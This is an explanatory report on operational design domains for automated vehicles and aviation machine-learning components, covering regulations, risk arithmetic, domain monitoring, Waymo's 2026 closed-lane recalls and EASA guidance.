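# Operational design domains for AI systems: setting bounds on human behaviour and using them in safety assurance

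## What an operational design domain is and what a safety argument does with it

An operational design domain (ODD) is the stated set of conditions for which engineers designed an automated system and argue that it is safe. The term comes from automated driving, where the conditions mostly concern road, weather, speed and time of day. Engineers now also apply it to ships, trains and farm robots. Every such system has limits, and a maker who writes them down can argue that the system is safe within them, which is much easier than arguing that it is safe everywhere.

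Most later definitions follow the one in J3016, a vocabulary of driving automation that the engineering society SAE International first issued in January 2014. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2018) defines an ODD as the "operating conditions under which a given driving automation system", or one of its features, "is specifically designed to function". Its non-exhaustive examples are restrictions of environment, geography and time of day, and the presence or absence of certain traffic or road features.

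One of SAE International's example ODDs suits a car that can drive itself in motorway traffic jams. It limits the feature to fully access-controlled freeways, in slow traffic and fair weather, on a well-kept road with good lane markings and no construction. The same feature might work well in heavy rain on a road full of junctions, but nobody has argued that it will. The conditions that the car actually meets, including rain and junctions, are its operating conditions in the everyday sense, and a good deal of safety engineering concerns the differences between them and the ODD.

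### A claim with a condition attached

A hazard is a situation that can lead to harm, for instance a camera missing a pedestrian. Risk combines the likelihood of the harm with its severity; for one fixed kind of harm, such as a fatal crash, it comes down to a rate per hour of use. The safety claim that goes with an ODD then has a conditional form: if the operating conditions lie inside the ODD, the risk is below a stated level. In symbols, with *r* for the stated level and the vertical bar for "given that":

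P(harm in an hour | conditions inside the ODD) ≤ *r*

An hour spent outside the ODD neither supports this claim nor refutes it.

Regulators have specified *r* only loosely. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs the approval of fully automated vehicles, gives a number only in a footnote. Its indicative criterion is 10⁻⁷ fatalities per hour of operation, or one death in ten million hours, based on accident data for buses, coaches, trucks and cars. A manufacturer may use another measure if it can show that the measure leads to an absence of unreasonable risk. The ODD condition is part of the legal test itself, because the regulation defines a risk as unreasonable if occupants and other road users face more of it than they would with a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations within the ODD.

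The first worldwide rules for driverless systems take a similar approach. A United Nations forum adopted them on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that manufacturers must demonstrate that their systems pose no unreasonable risk, and that the systems must drive at least as well as a competent human. The law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the draft contained no quantitative performance requirements.

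Manufacturers supply a safety case instead of a test score. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. In Sidley's account of the draft, the case must show that any remaining risk is below the "unreasonable" threshold. The manufacturer must also describe the ODD, including its geographic limits, the roads and their speed limits, weather and lighting, and other road users. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) calls the safety case the most widely used approach for developing safety-critical autonomous systems. *Assured Autonomy* (2020) points out that a safety case is useful only in its intended context, which includes the assumptions behind the reasoning as well as the physical environment.

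Much therefore depends on how well the maker defines the ODD. In *Defining the operating environment*, guidance from the University of York, Hawkins explains that engineers use the ODD to define test environments, set up simulations and judge whether their data cover enough conditions. A condition missing from the ODD will tend to be missing from the tests too. Hawkins gives the example of cameras that work poorly in bright sunlight at oblique angles. If the ODD has no entry for lighting, a car heading into a low sun is still inside its domain, even though the claim about the domain may be false there. No exit detector will catch this, because the detector checks conditions against the same incomplete list.

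If a maker cannot demonstrate enough safety inside the domain, Hawkins proposes restricting the domain further. This can make the safety claim supportable, but the system will then spend more of its time outside the domain unless people change how they use it. At the other extreme, the standard *Road Vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* treats the ODD of a car with full driving automation as unlimited, so the car has no boundary to detect, but its maker must demonstrate safety in all conditions.

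### Three duties that follow from the condition

The safety claim holds only inside the domain, so people are protected only if the system stays inside it or copes with leaving it. Hawkins therefore asks the manufacturer to show that the vehicle operates safely within the defined conditions, detects when they no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state.

A system can be unsafe inside its domain even when all its parts are reliable. The European Commission distinguishes hazards caused by malfunctions from hazards that arise when everything is working, such as a missed detection, fog, or "reasonably foreseeable misuse" by occupants and other road users. Foreseeable misuse is use that the maker did not intend but could reasonably have expected. For example, a driver may come to trust a driver-assistance feature too much and stop watching the road. SAE International lists such complacent over-reliance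 among the reasons for monitoring the user. The European definition makes foreseeable misuse part of operational safety, so a manufacturer seeking approval for a driverless vehicle must address it in the safety argument even if the manual advises against it.

An ODD exit occurs when operating conditions stop satisfying the ODD, whether or not the vehicle detects the change. This can happen without the car going anywhere unusual. For example, the joint ISO and SAE text, *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*, describes a traffic-jam feature that reaches its ODD exit when the traffic clears. *Narrow frame provides safety*, from the German research organisation Fraunhofer, describes software that continuously checks actual conditions against the ODD and triggers an exit event when the two no longer match. The European Commission also requires the system to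 anticipate exits, which makes sense because a vehicle needs time and road to stop. A deployed system's surroundings also change over the years it is in use, and *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* warns that in complex environments it is not simple to tell when this has happened.

The safe state is usually a minimal risk condition, which the joint ISO and SAE text defines as "a stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. Depending on the level of automation, either a person takes over or the system stops the car itself. In Fraunhofer's example, a car that has left its domain drives to a nearby roadside car park and waits for instructions. Stopping reduces the risk but does not remove it. *Proceedings of the 3rd International Workshop on Autonomous Systems Safety* (2023) refers to San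 Francisco's robotaxis and concludes that a simple stop is not always the safest way for a system to fail.

### What the hours outside cost

Some invented figures show how much can depend on the edge of the domain. Suppose that a system causes harm at a rate of one in a million per hour inside its ODD and one in a thousand per hour outside, and that it spends 1% of its hours outside without noticing. The total is

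0.99 × 10⁻⁶ + 0.01 × 10⁻³ ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁵

or about 1.1 in 100,000 per hour. Roughly 91% of that comes from the 1% of hours spent outside. The conditional claim of one in a million is still true, and the system is eleven times as dangerous as a reader of that claim alone would suppose.

The same sum can include detection and the safe state. Let *p* be the share of hours outside the domain, and *d* the share of those hours in which the system has noticed and reached its safe state. Then

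total risk = (1 − *p*) × *r*(inside) + *p* × [*d* × *r*(safe state) + (1 − *d*) × *r*(outside)]

Making the system safer inside the domain lowers *r*(inside), better detection raises *d*, and a better stopping place lowers *r*(safe state). The table shows variations on the example, with all rates in millionths per hour.

| Case | From hours inside | From hours outside | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 0.99 | 10.00 | 10.99 |
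| Ten times safer inside | 0.10 | 10.00 | 10.10 |
| Unnoticed hours outside cut from 1% to 0.1% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| Still 1% outside, but in nine-tenths of those hours the system is in a safe state with a risk of 10 millionths | 0.99 | 1.09 | 2.08 |

Reducing the risk inside the domain tenfold might take years of engineering and would lower the total risk by 8%. Detecting 90% of the time the system spends outside the domain, and switching it to a safe state, would lower the total by about 81%, even if that state is ten times as risky as normal driving.

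If the outside rate of one in a thousand referred to deaths, a system that was flawless inside its domain could spend only one hour in ten thousand outside it unnoticed, or about a third of a second in every hour, before it exceeded the European footnote's figure of 10⁻⁷.

Risk rarely jumps a thousandfold at the ODD boundary. A cautious maker sets the boundary well short of the conditions where the system starts to fail, so slightly more rain than the ODD permits may change almost nothing. The rate outside the ODD is therefore an average over mild and severe departures. The maker is also likely to have the least evidence for this rate, because the ODD shapes the tests, the simulations and the data. *p* depends heavily on who uses the system and how, which laboratory work on the vehicle alone cannot reveal.

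### Surroundings, system and people

A domain can bound the surroundings, the system's own state, or people's behaviour. Written driving domains deal mainly with the surroundings. The European Commission lists these conditions for a driverless vehicle to recognise: rain and snow, time of day, light, fog, lane markings, road category and, where it applies, geographical area.

An ODD can also include limits on the system's own state. Another SAE International example is a vehicle for use on a military base in daylight at no more than 25 mph, and speed is a property of the vehicle. A maker could also list "all cameras working" as a condition, but SAE International treats system failures separately from ODD exits. Either can trigger the same fallback.

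An ODD commonly records that pedestrians or other vehicles may be present, but not what they will do. WMG's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), a University of Warwick proposal to amend the text of the UN rules, states that the ODD does not define traffic behaviour, so the passage on safety cases needs to mention such behaviour separately. However, a list of ODD factors by Koopman and Fratrik, which Hawkins reproduces, includes expectations about interaction, such as traffic laws and social norms.

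The rest of this report is mainly about limits on people's behaviour. A car's designers can say a great deal about safety in terms of roads and weather, but a conversational system's operating conditions are largely what users type, so its designers have much less besides behaviour to bound. A safety argument can include such a limit as an assumption, a rule or an enforced restriction, and each needs different evidence.

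A behavioural assumption is a stated limit on what designers assume people around or using the system will do. The European Commission requires a driverless vehicle, at speeds up to 60 km/h in town and country, to avoid hitting an unobstructed pedestrian who crosses at no more than 5 km/h, or a cyclist who crosses at no more than 15 km/h. Five kilometres an hour is a walking pace, and a running child is faster. Beyond those speeds, if the vehicle can no longer avoid the collision, it may switch to softening the impact, but only if the manufacturer can show that doing so makes people safer. The figures therefore limit the full duty to avoid a collision, and a mathematical treatment can turn such a limit into an explicit set of human actions that the system must withstand. Assumptions need evidence about real conduct. For those in scenarios that manufacturers construct themselves, the Commission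 asks for material such as data collection campaigns, accident records and studies of realistic driving behaviour.

A rule in a manual, contract or traffic law can settle who is responsible without reducing the risk. For example, SAE International defines the driver's role by what the driver is supposed to do under the system's design, so someone who neglects to watch the road while adaptive cruise control is on "still has the role of driver". That definition is sensible for a vocabulary, but it doesn't describe how drivers behave. A safety case based on the assumption that drivers do what their role requires would leave out the inattentive ones, so it needs evidence of how often drivers comply.

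Enforcement makes the excluded behaviour impossible or at least difficult while the system runs. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) gives an example in its provisions on automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself. Where the ODD excludes occupants, the manufacturer must ensure that the feature can operate only when no person or animal is inside. Where the ODD permits occupants, the manufacturer must take measures against their foreseeable misuse. If the system recognises misuse, the car must go directly to a minimal risk condition.

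Suppose a car park posts a sign forbidding people to ride in a self-parking car, and somebody does so anyway in one trip out of a hundred. If we count trips as hours, the system is outside its domain 1% of the time, as in the earlier worked example. Now add a sensor that stops the car from starting when someone is inside, but misses one occupied car in a hundred. If people keep trying at the same rate, the share of time outside the domain falls to one in ten thousand, and the contribution from that time falls from ten millionths to a tenth of a millionth. The maker now mostly needs evidence about the sensor, which engineers can test.

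A manufacturer can enforce limits only on what it controls. It cannot make pedestrians cross slowly, but it can restrict the vehicle to places where few of them cross. Restricting the traffic-jam feature to access-controlled motorways does this, so a limit on the surroundings also acts as a limit on people.

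## How a driving domain is written, monitored and enforced

Manufacturers write an ODD by choosing attributes, such as rainfall or road type, and setting permitted values for each. Engineers derive test scenarios from these values and measure how much of the domain the tests cover. While the vehicle is in service, software compares the operating conditions with the same values and starts a response when they no longer match. The robotaxi company Waymo provides an example, having twice recalled its cars in 2026 for driving into closed freeway lanes.

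### Choosing attributes and setting values

Published taxonomies give manufacturers a list of attributes to consider. PAS 1883, which the British Standards Institution first issued in 2020, has three top-level groups: scenery, environmental conditions and dynamic elements. Scenery includes road types, junctions and temporary structures such as roadworks. Environmental conditions include weather, light and connectivity, and the dynamic elements are the surrounding traffic and the vehicle's own motion. ISO 34503, an international standard from 2023, keeps these groups and adds requirements for the format of an ODD. ASAM OpenODD, from an association that maintains data formats for vehicle simulation, focuses on how to write a domain in a form that software can read, so that a simulator can check whether a scenario lies inside it.

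A taxonomy supplies the headings, and the manufacturer must supply the values. Here is a small specimen for an invented robotaxi.

| Attribute | Permitted | Excluded | Source of the live value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road type | City streets; motorways | Unpaved roads; level crossings | Stored map |
| Roadworks | Open lanes beside closed ones, at up to 50 km/h | The closed lanes themselves | Cameras; laser scanner; roadworks notices |
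| Traffic control | Lights, signs and markings | Junctions where a person directs traffic | Cameras |
| Traffic density | Sparse, dense or queueing | Nothing | Cameras |
| Rain | Up to 10 mm an hour | More than 10 mm an hour | Rain sensor; weather service |
| Snow or ice on the road | None | Any | Cameras; thermometer; wheel slip |
| Light | Day; dusk; night with street lamps | Night without street lamps | Light sensor; stored map |
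| Own speed | Up to 100 km/h | Above 100 km/h | Wheel sensors |

The last column matters as much as the limits, because a car cannot always measure a limit directly. A test engineer can set a sprinkler to 10 mm of rain an hour, but a car's camera does not measure rainfall. The manufacturer has to fit a suitable sensor, rely on a weather service, or restate the limit as something the car can measure, such as the distance at which its cameras can still detect lane markings. For a component that learns from examples, engineers can also derive limits from its training data.

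The manufacturer also needs a rule for conditions that the table omits, such as hail. If the rule excludes all unlisted conditions, the safety claim covers only conditions the manufacturer considered, but the car would have to stop for many harmless unlisted ones, most of which it has no detector for. If the rule permits all unlisted conditions, the car keeps going and the safety claim extends to untested conditions.

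The ODD that California approved for Waymo is mostly permissive. Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* (2026) to the California Public Utilities Commission reproduces it. The domain covers every type of road that a ride-hailing service can reach, including freeways, at all speed limits and all hours, in all rain and fog. Apart from setting the boundary of the mapped service area, it explicitly excludes only "widespread snow or ice accumulation on the roadway". It has no entry for construction zones, closed lanes or police officers directing traffic, the conditions behind the November recalls.

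### From the list to test scenarios

An entry such as "open lanes beside closed ones" is too broad to test directly, so engineers first describe a scene in words, such as a car approaching cones that close the right-hand lane of a motorway. They then set ranges for variables like the car's speed and the spacing of the cones, and pick exact numbers for each run in a simulator or on a test track.

Coverage measures how much of the domain these runs reach, and the figure depends heavily on what the engineers count. Take five attributes from the specimen: two road types, roadworks present or absent, three levels of rain, three kinds of light and three densities of traffic. The number of combinations is

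2 × 2 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 108

Nine carefully chosen tests can include every possible pair of values, such as "motorway" with "closed lane", or "dusk" with "dense traffic". An engineer could report those nine tests as 100% coverage of pairs or as 8% coverage of full combinations. The tests might include a closed lane on a motorway only once, in queueing traffic on a dry day. Including every combination of three values would take at least 27 tests.

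One successful run per combination is also weak evidence. Suppose that a car wrongly enters a closed lane in a fraction *q* of the closures it meets. The chance that it gets through *n* independent closures without a mistake is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that *q* is below 1%, engineers need

(1 − 0.01)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

which requires 299 closures without a single failure. For a limit of one in a thousand, they need about 3,000. A simulator can produce that many in an afternoon, but the result is only as good as the simulated cones.

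### The domain of an actual service

A service's target operational domain, or target domain, is the set of conditions to which it will expose a vehicle. Ideally, the target domain lies entirely inside the ODD. If it doesn't, the operator can ask the manufacturer for evidence to support a wider ODD, cut back the service, or rely on the vehicle to detect when it leaves the ODD.

The earlier sum for total risk included *p*, the share of hours spent outside the ODD. This share depends on the target domain as well as the vehicle. Suppose the specimen robotaxi runs day and night, first in a city where rain exceeds 10 mm an hour for 20 hours a year, then in one where it does so for 100 hours. If this rain is the only condition that takes it outside its ODD, *p* is about 0.2% in the first city and 1.1% in the second. The vehicle, its ODD and its laboratory test results are the same in both cities,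 but safety in the second depends five times as much on exit detection.

Waymo's freeway service is an example of an operator keeping the target domain smaller than the ODD. In March 2025, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) approved ODD wording that includes freeways. Waymo first opened freeways in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix to a limited group of public riders that November, as ABC11's *Waymo self-driving cars to hit Los Angeles, San Francisco Bay Area, Phoenix* (2025) reported. The approved text allows Waymo to restrict some or all of its cars at certain times of day, around certain road features or in certain weather, under what the company calls dynamic operating parameters. A car that encounters conditions outside these narrower limits should be able to reach a minimal risk condition, as it should at the edge of the ODD.

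This flexibility lets a company react to a problem within hours, without waiting for a regulator to amend a permit. As a result, the public document gives only the outer limit, and the limits in force on a given evening are known mainly to the company. German law deals with the two domains separately. Under a 2021 act, the federal motor transport authority issues an operating permit for the vehicle, and a state authority approves the area where it will run.

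### Detecting an exit and responding to it

*Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) sets out a University of York method that includes operation outside the domain in the safety case from the start. The top-level claim is that the system is sufficiently safe throughout its operational life. The method divides this into a claim about operation inside the defined context and a claim that the system "remains sufficiently safe when outside" it. The context consists of the system's autonomous capabilities, its operating scenarios and a domain model, which serves as the ODD.

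The seventh of the eight stages, out-of-context operation assurance, is devoted to the second claim. Engineers first assess how the system might end up operating outside its domain. Hawkins and colleagues distinguish planned operation, in which a person takes control, from unplanned excursions. The engineers must then provide assurance that the system recognises the boundary and leaves and re-enters the domain safely. Finally, they define a minimum risk strategy for the time outside, validate it, and demonstrate that the system satisfies it.

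A monitor can find that an attribute is inside its limits, outside them, or unknown, for instance because a lorry is hiding the road ahead. If the car carries on whenever a value is unknown, it will sometimes leave its domain undetected, but if it stops every time, it will often stop unnecessarily. If each car in a fleet of 4,000 drives ten hours a day and has one false alarm per thousand hours, the fleet will make 40 unnecessary stops a day, some of them perhaps on motorways, where a stationary car is a hazard.

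The monitor must also recognise conditions far enough ahead for the car to respond. A car travelling at 100 km/h and braking at 3 metres per second squared needs about 96 metres to slow to the 50 km/h that the specimen allows beside roadworks. If the software takes a second to confirm that it has detected cones, the car covers another 28 metres. It must therefore first detect the cones at least 124 metres away, in whatever rain and darkness the ODD permits. A monitor that recognises every closure, but only from 60 metres away, would leave the car too little room to slow down despite its perfect detection rate.

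The best response depends on which condition has failed. In heavy rain a car can usually leave the motorway and park. A car that has already entered a closed lane may have workers in front of it and fast traffic beside it, so neither stopping at once nor merging back is clearly safe. The car also needs a rule for when to resume driving. If the limit is 10 mm of rain an hour and the rate fluctuates around it, a car with a single threshold will keep stopping and starting, so engineers might let it resume only when the rate falls below 8 mm an hour.

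To get evidence for this part of the safety case, engineers need to test the car outside its ODD and record how often it detects that it is outside, how long detection takes and where the car ends up. These results give estimates for *d* and *r*(safe state) in the earlier sum. Hawkins and colleagues restrict their method to work done before deployment. They leave monitoring and repair in service to the operator's safety management, where most of what went wrong at Waymo in 2026 came to light.

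### Waymo's closed lanes and hand signals

*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), lists six events in Phoenix in which a car drove past signs announcing a ramp closure and into a planned construction zone. One happened on 11 April 2026 and five on 19 April. On 18 May seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving after both groups of events, and on 8 June its safety board decided on a recall, which covered 3,871 vehicles with the company's fifth-generation driving system. Waymo began updating the software on 16 June, started returning cars to freeways on 25 June and completed the update by 29 June.

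Waymo said the software may have failed to recognise the construction zone, given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. The first is a failure of detection, which a better monitor might fix. In the second, the car may have detected the cones correctly but driven between them anyway because it gave more weight to avoiding another hazard. This second failure requires a freeway, a closed lane and another hazard at the same time, so tests that cover every pair of conditions can easily miss it.

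The software remedy dealt with both causes by improving recognition of construction zones and raising their priority relative to other hazards. NHTSA also records that cars would slow down when they detected that they might be in a construction zone, and that Waymo made more remote assistance possible for cars that had entered one. These last two changes concern what happens after a car has left its driving domain, and they would have been unnecessary if Waymo had expected perfect detection.

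An earlier recall, over flooding, involved only a failure of response. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a car on a faster road might detect a flooded lane that it could not cross, and slow down without stopping. Waymo in effect reduced the target domain while it worked on a permanent remedy. It tightened the weather limits on its service and updated its maps, as NHTSA noted in acknowledging the recall. All affected cars had the interim update by 20 April.

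The June remedy did not end the freeway problem. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight further closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November. On 6 November Waymo updated its software to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", according to the recall notice quoted in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). On 9 November, three more cars entered freeway lanes that workers had closed with cones. The next day, according to Rivers, a Waymo car tried to overtake police who were slowing traffic with a rolling roadblock, and drove briefly on the hard shoulder.

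California's DMV then barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling the operations "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo stopped freeway driving across the country and, on 19 November, filed two recalls, each apparently covering its entire fleet of 4,488 vehicles. Staying off freeways is the interim remedy for the closed-lane problem, and at the end of November Waymo was still working on a permanent one.

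The other November recall concerned junctions where police or emergency workers direct traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) describes the collision that led to it. A Waymo car followed an officer's directions, and then something temporarily blocked the car's view of the officer. Rivers describes the fault as a failure to stay stopped. A human driver would assume that an instruction to wait still applies when a van passes in front of the officer. A monitor that checks only what the sensors currently detect would lose the instruction once the officer was hidden, so the software has to keep a record of conditions it can no longer observe. Waymo completed an update for this on 6 November, before it filed the recall.

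The specimen table above excludes closed lanes by name, so under that table the cars failed to detect a condition outside the ODD. The California text never mentions closed lanes. On a literal reading, a freeway with roadworks is still a freeway and therefore inside the domain, so the incidents count directly against the claim that the system is safe there. Somebody could reply that a closed lane is not a road that a ride-hailing service can reach, which would make each incident an undetected ODD exit. The incidents would then not count against the claim about operation inside the domain, although the danger to the workers would be the same. The York method has an advantage here because it makes the manufacturer answer for the incidents under either reading.

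In Waymo's defence, Claims Journal reports the company's statements that none of the closed-lane events in the November recall involved a collision or an injury, and that its technology outperforms comparable human drivers. However, the published comparison that Waymo cited to the California commission in January 2026 used human crash rates on surface streets, so it could not show how the cars compared with people on freeways, the part of the domain in question.

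The incidents were also clustered, which makes it harder to prove that a remedy works. The two closed-lane recalls list at least 24 entries into closed lanes or construction zones, and 15 of them happened on three days. Cars with the same software and maps are likely to make the same mistake at the same closure, so a hundred correct passes through one closure are much weaker evidence than correct passes through a hundred different closures. The figure of 299 closures without an error was calculated as if each pass were an independent test, so it is a minimum. Waymo faces a similar question about its remedy for school buses. Claims Journal reports that NHTSA is examining whether a software update from late 2025 failed to stop the cars from passing buses with flashing red lights, because most of the violations came after Waymo said it had deployed the remedy.

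### What regulators require of a domain

The United Nations regulation on automated driving systems is now numbered 185, according to *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* (2026) from GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules. When the draft came before the UN forum in March 2026, Japan's representative said it relied more on safety management, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict test methods with pass or fail criteria. An approval authority will therefore spend much of its effort judging the manufacturer's argument about its own ODD. The security firm AUTOCRYPT notes in *The UN GTR for ADS* that the comparison with a competent human driver applies within the ODD.

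The companion global technical regulation has similar content. As proposed, it requires manufacturers to combine simulation, track tests and real-world tests, document a safety case, and monitor and report on their vehicles after deployment, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). The duty to monitor is particularly relevant to closed lanes, since the Waymo incidents that led to the recalls occurred on public roads.

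The UN texts do not yet include a common vocabulary for ODDs. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS IWG*, which lists future work for the expert group behind the rules, includes a taxonomy for describing ODDs among the items missing from the original versions. Manufacturers can use ISO 34503 or PAS 1883, both of which have an entry for roadworks. But the UN texts do not require a list of headings, so a manufacturer that omits roadworks leaves no blank entry for an assessor to notice. Draft guidance on interpreting the rules does cover ODDs, according to GlobalAutoRegs, and the experts planned to submit a revised version in September 2026.

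In the United States, NHTSA oversees recalls, while California's DMV approves ODDs through state permits. California's regulations define an ODD much as SAE International does, but also name speed range and "other domain constraints". A company that carries passengers must also update its safety plan with the state's Public Utilities Commission when a change to its operations would materially affect the plan. The November 2026 ban in effect removed one road type from an ODD the DMV had already approved.

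California revised its rules on 28 April 2026, strengthening the DMV's powers to collect data and enforce them. The California State Assembly (2026) called the revision the most significant update since the state first allowed driverless vehicles in 2018. According to Sierra Daily News, local emergency officials can also send manufacturers a temporary restricted zone, which automated vehicles must leave and may not enter until the incident is over. The car does not need to recognise the hazard, because the excluded area is sent to it. Waymo's June remedy included a similar measure for planned construction zones. Advance notices could keep cars away from many closures, but they would not have helped with the rolling roadblock, which the police created while traffic was moving.

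## Operating limits in aviation and domains for learned components

Aviation authorities limited how aircraft operate long before the term ODD was in use. An authority issues a type certificate for one stated design, and the manufacturer needs further approval to change that design. Engineers demonstrate that the design is safe throughout its flight envelope, the set of permitted combinations of quantities such as speed, altitude and load. The flight manual lists the resulting limitations, including maximum speeds and weights, and the crew must keep to them.

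Aircraft also have a margin beyond their operating limits. The structure of a large airliner must carry at least 2.5 times the aircraft's weight in normal use, and it must survive 1.5 times that load. Engineers can calculate this margin because metal bends gradually and according to known laws. A neural network's output can change abruptly between two inputs that look the same to a person, so a network that works at the edge of its domain may fail just beyond it.

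The traditional arrangement also depends on the crew. In *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, a position paper from the University of York, Ryan and McDermid point out that simple sensors can show when a physical condition such as temperature leaves its range. A human operator also understands the environment in broadly the same way as the designers, and can act when something is wrong. Neither is true of a component that has learned its task from examples, so European regulators now ask for a separate, more detailed domain for such components.

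### One domain for the system, another for the learned component

In its March 2024 *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) accepts that aircraft makers already record operating conditions, but considers the practice not formal enough for systems that contain machine learning. It asks for an operational domain for the whole system and an ODD for the "AI/ML constituent", which is the trained model together with the parts that prepare its inputs and process its outputs.

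EASA's terms can confuse people from the car industry. Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* that a carmaker's ODD is close to EASA's operational domain, while EASA's ODD describes the conditions for one component.

Take an invented landing system that uses a camera and a neural network to find the runway.

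| Condition | Operational domain of the landing system | ODD of the learned component |
|---|---|---|
| Visibility | 800 m or more | 1,500 m or more |
| Crosswind | Up to 25 knots | Runway up to 12° from the aircraft's heading |
| Descent angle | 2.5° to 3.5° | 2° to 4° |
| Camera blur | No entry | Up to 3 pixels |

Each row shows a different relationship that EASA allows for. The visibility limit is stricter for the component because the network performs less well in haze. Crosswind affects the network only by changing the image, because a pilot flying at 140 knots has to turn the aircraft about 10° into a 25-knot crosswind to stay on course. The range of descent angles is wider than the system needs, which EASA permits in exceptional cases to improve the model's performance. Blur is relevant only to the component. EASA also lets one range depend on another, so the blur limit could be lower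 at night.

With visibility at 1,000 metres, this aircraft is inside its operational domain but the network is outside its ODD. The landing system therefore needs a monitor to detect when the network is outside its ODD, and another source of guidance, such as radio signals, to take over. If the designers have planned for this, the aircraft can continue its flight, and even its approach, when one component leaves its ODD.

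EASA asks applicants for evidence at both levels. For the system, they describe its users, tasks and scenarios, including scenarios where it does not perform as expected. For the component, they trace each ODD parameter to the corresponding entry in the operational domain, if there is one. They also specify how the system will monitor the ODD and detect inputs unlike those in the training data. Further requirements cover the data's origin, accuracy and labelling, whether the data represent the intended use, and how independent the test data are from the training data. All of this is part of what EASA calls learning assurance, the planned work of showing that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process and that the model performs adequately on new data. The guidance covers only models that stay frozen after approval.

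Werner and colleagues add two columns to the kind of table that ISO 34503 uses for cars. One records the sensor that supplies each value, and the other records how often the values occur. Frequencies matter because any estimate of a model's performance on new data assumes that those data come from the same distribution as the test data. Suppose the runway finder misses 0.1% of runways by day and 2% at night. If 5% of the test images show night landings, the average error is about 0.2%. An airline that lands half its flights at night would see an error of about 1.05%, roughly five times as much, even if every flight stayed within the permitted ranges.

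EASA sets these objectives without prescribing methods for meeting them, and Werner and colleagues try to supply one. Their method depends on the assumption that conditions missing from the table do not affect the system, and they say that developers must check this assumption. For the component's ODD, experts do much of this check by reviewing the list of parameters.

### Where the rules stood in late 2026

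The guidance is a step towards rules. On 10 November 2025 EASA proposed detailed specifications on trustworthy AI in response to the European Union's AI Act. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported that the consultation would last three months and that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply the framework to each area of aviation. The terms of reference, EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, base the rulemaking on the March 2024 guidance, and therefore on its two levels of domain.

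EASA published a proposed third issue of the guidance on 3 June 2026 and took comments until 12 August. The proposed issue has a wider scope, which includes reinforcement learning and operations in which the human user is remote or absent (EASA, 2026). For a conference of Asia-Pacific regulators that September, EASA (2026) suggested questions that an authority could ask an applicant. They cover the boundaries of the intended operational domain and include "What should the system not be used for?" Having to name excluded uses makes it harder for an applicant to leave them unstated.

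The industry standard, which SAE International and the European standards body EUROCAE are writing jointly as ARP6983 and ED-324, is also late. In August 2025, slides from SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) gave June 2026 as the target for publication. The working group's web page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, still lists the standard as a draft and now gives a target of 31 December 2026. The first issue will cover only supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, and only models that do not adapt in service. It will go no higher than development assurance level C, leaving levels A and B, which are for functions whose failure could have catastrophic or hazardous effects, to a later issue.

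### Sorting data by their place in the domain

The draft standard draws on a method from *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla et al., 2023), written by specialists from Thales, Airbus, NASA's Ames Research Center and a consultancy. The method describes a domain by its parameters, their permitted ranges and, where relevant, how often values occur over a period. The parameters cover the environment, the operation of the aircraft and the health of the system. The health parameters determine whether a component must keep working after, for example, a sensor failure, which the car standards usually leave outside the ODD.

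One worked example is a learned component for take-off. Its operational design domain (ODD) covers speeds from zero to Mach 0.4 (40% of the speed of sound) and altitudes from 1,300 feet below sea level to 15,000 feet above it. The model inside the component has a narrower ODD that starts at sea level, because there are too few data on take-offs below that to train it. At an airport below sea level, the component must handle the inputs without passing them to the model.

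Kaakai and colleagues then classify data by their relation to the domain. The examples here are relative to the model's ODD.

| Class | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Correct data in the interior | Mach 0.225 at 14,000 feet |
| Edge case | One parameter at its limit | Mach 0.1 at sea level |
| Feasible corner case | Several parameters at their limits, in a condition that can occur | Mach 0.4 at sea level |
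| Infeasible corner case | Several parameters at their limits, in a condition that should not occur | Mach 0 at 15,000 feet, where there are no runways |
| Outlier | Data outside the domain | Mach 0.4 at 1,300 feet below sea level |
| Inlier | An error that puts data in the interior | Mach 0.35 at 20,000 feet, recorded as 2,000 feet |
| Novelty | Data inside only because the domain lacks a parameter | Take-off in unusually warm air, when temperature has no entry |

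The classes are useful because they need different defences. A monitor can catch outliers by comparing each value with its range, and can watch for extreme values at the edges. It cannot catch an altitude of 2,000 feet that should have been 20,000, because 2,000 is an ordinary value. For such inliers, Kaakai and colleagues suggest cross-checking against an independent second source.

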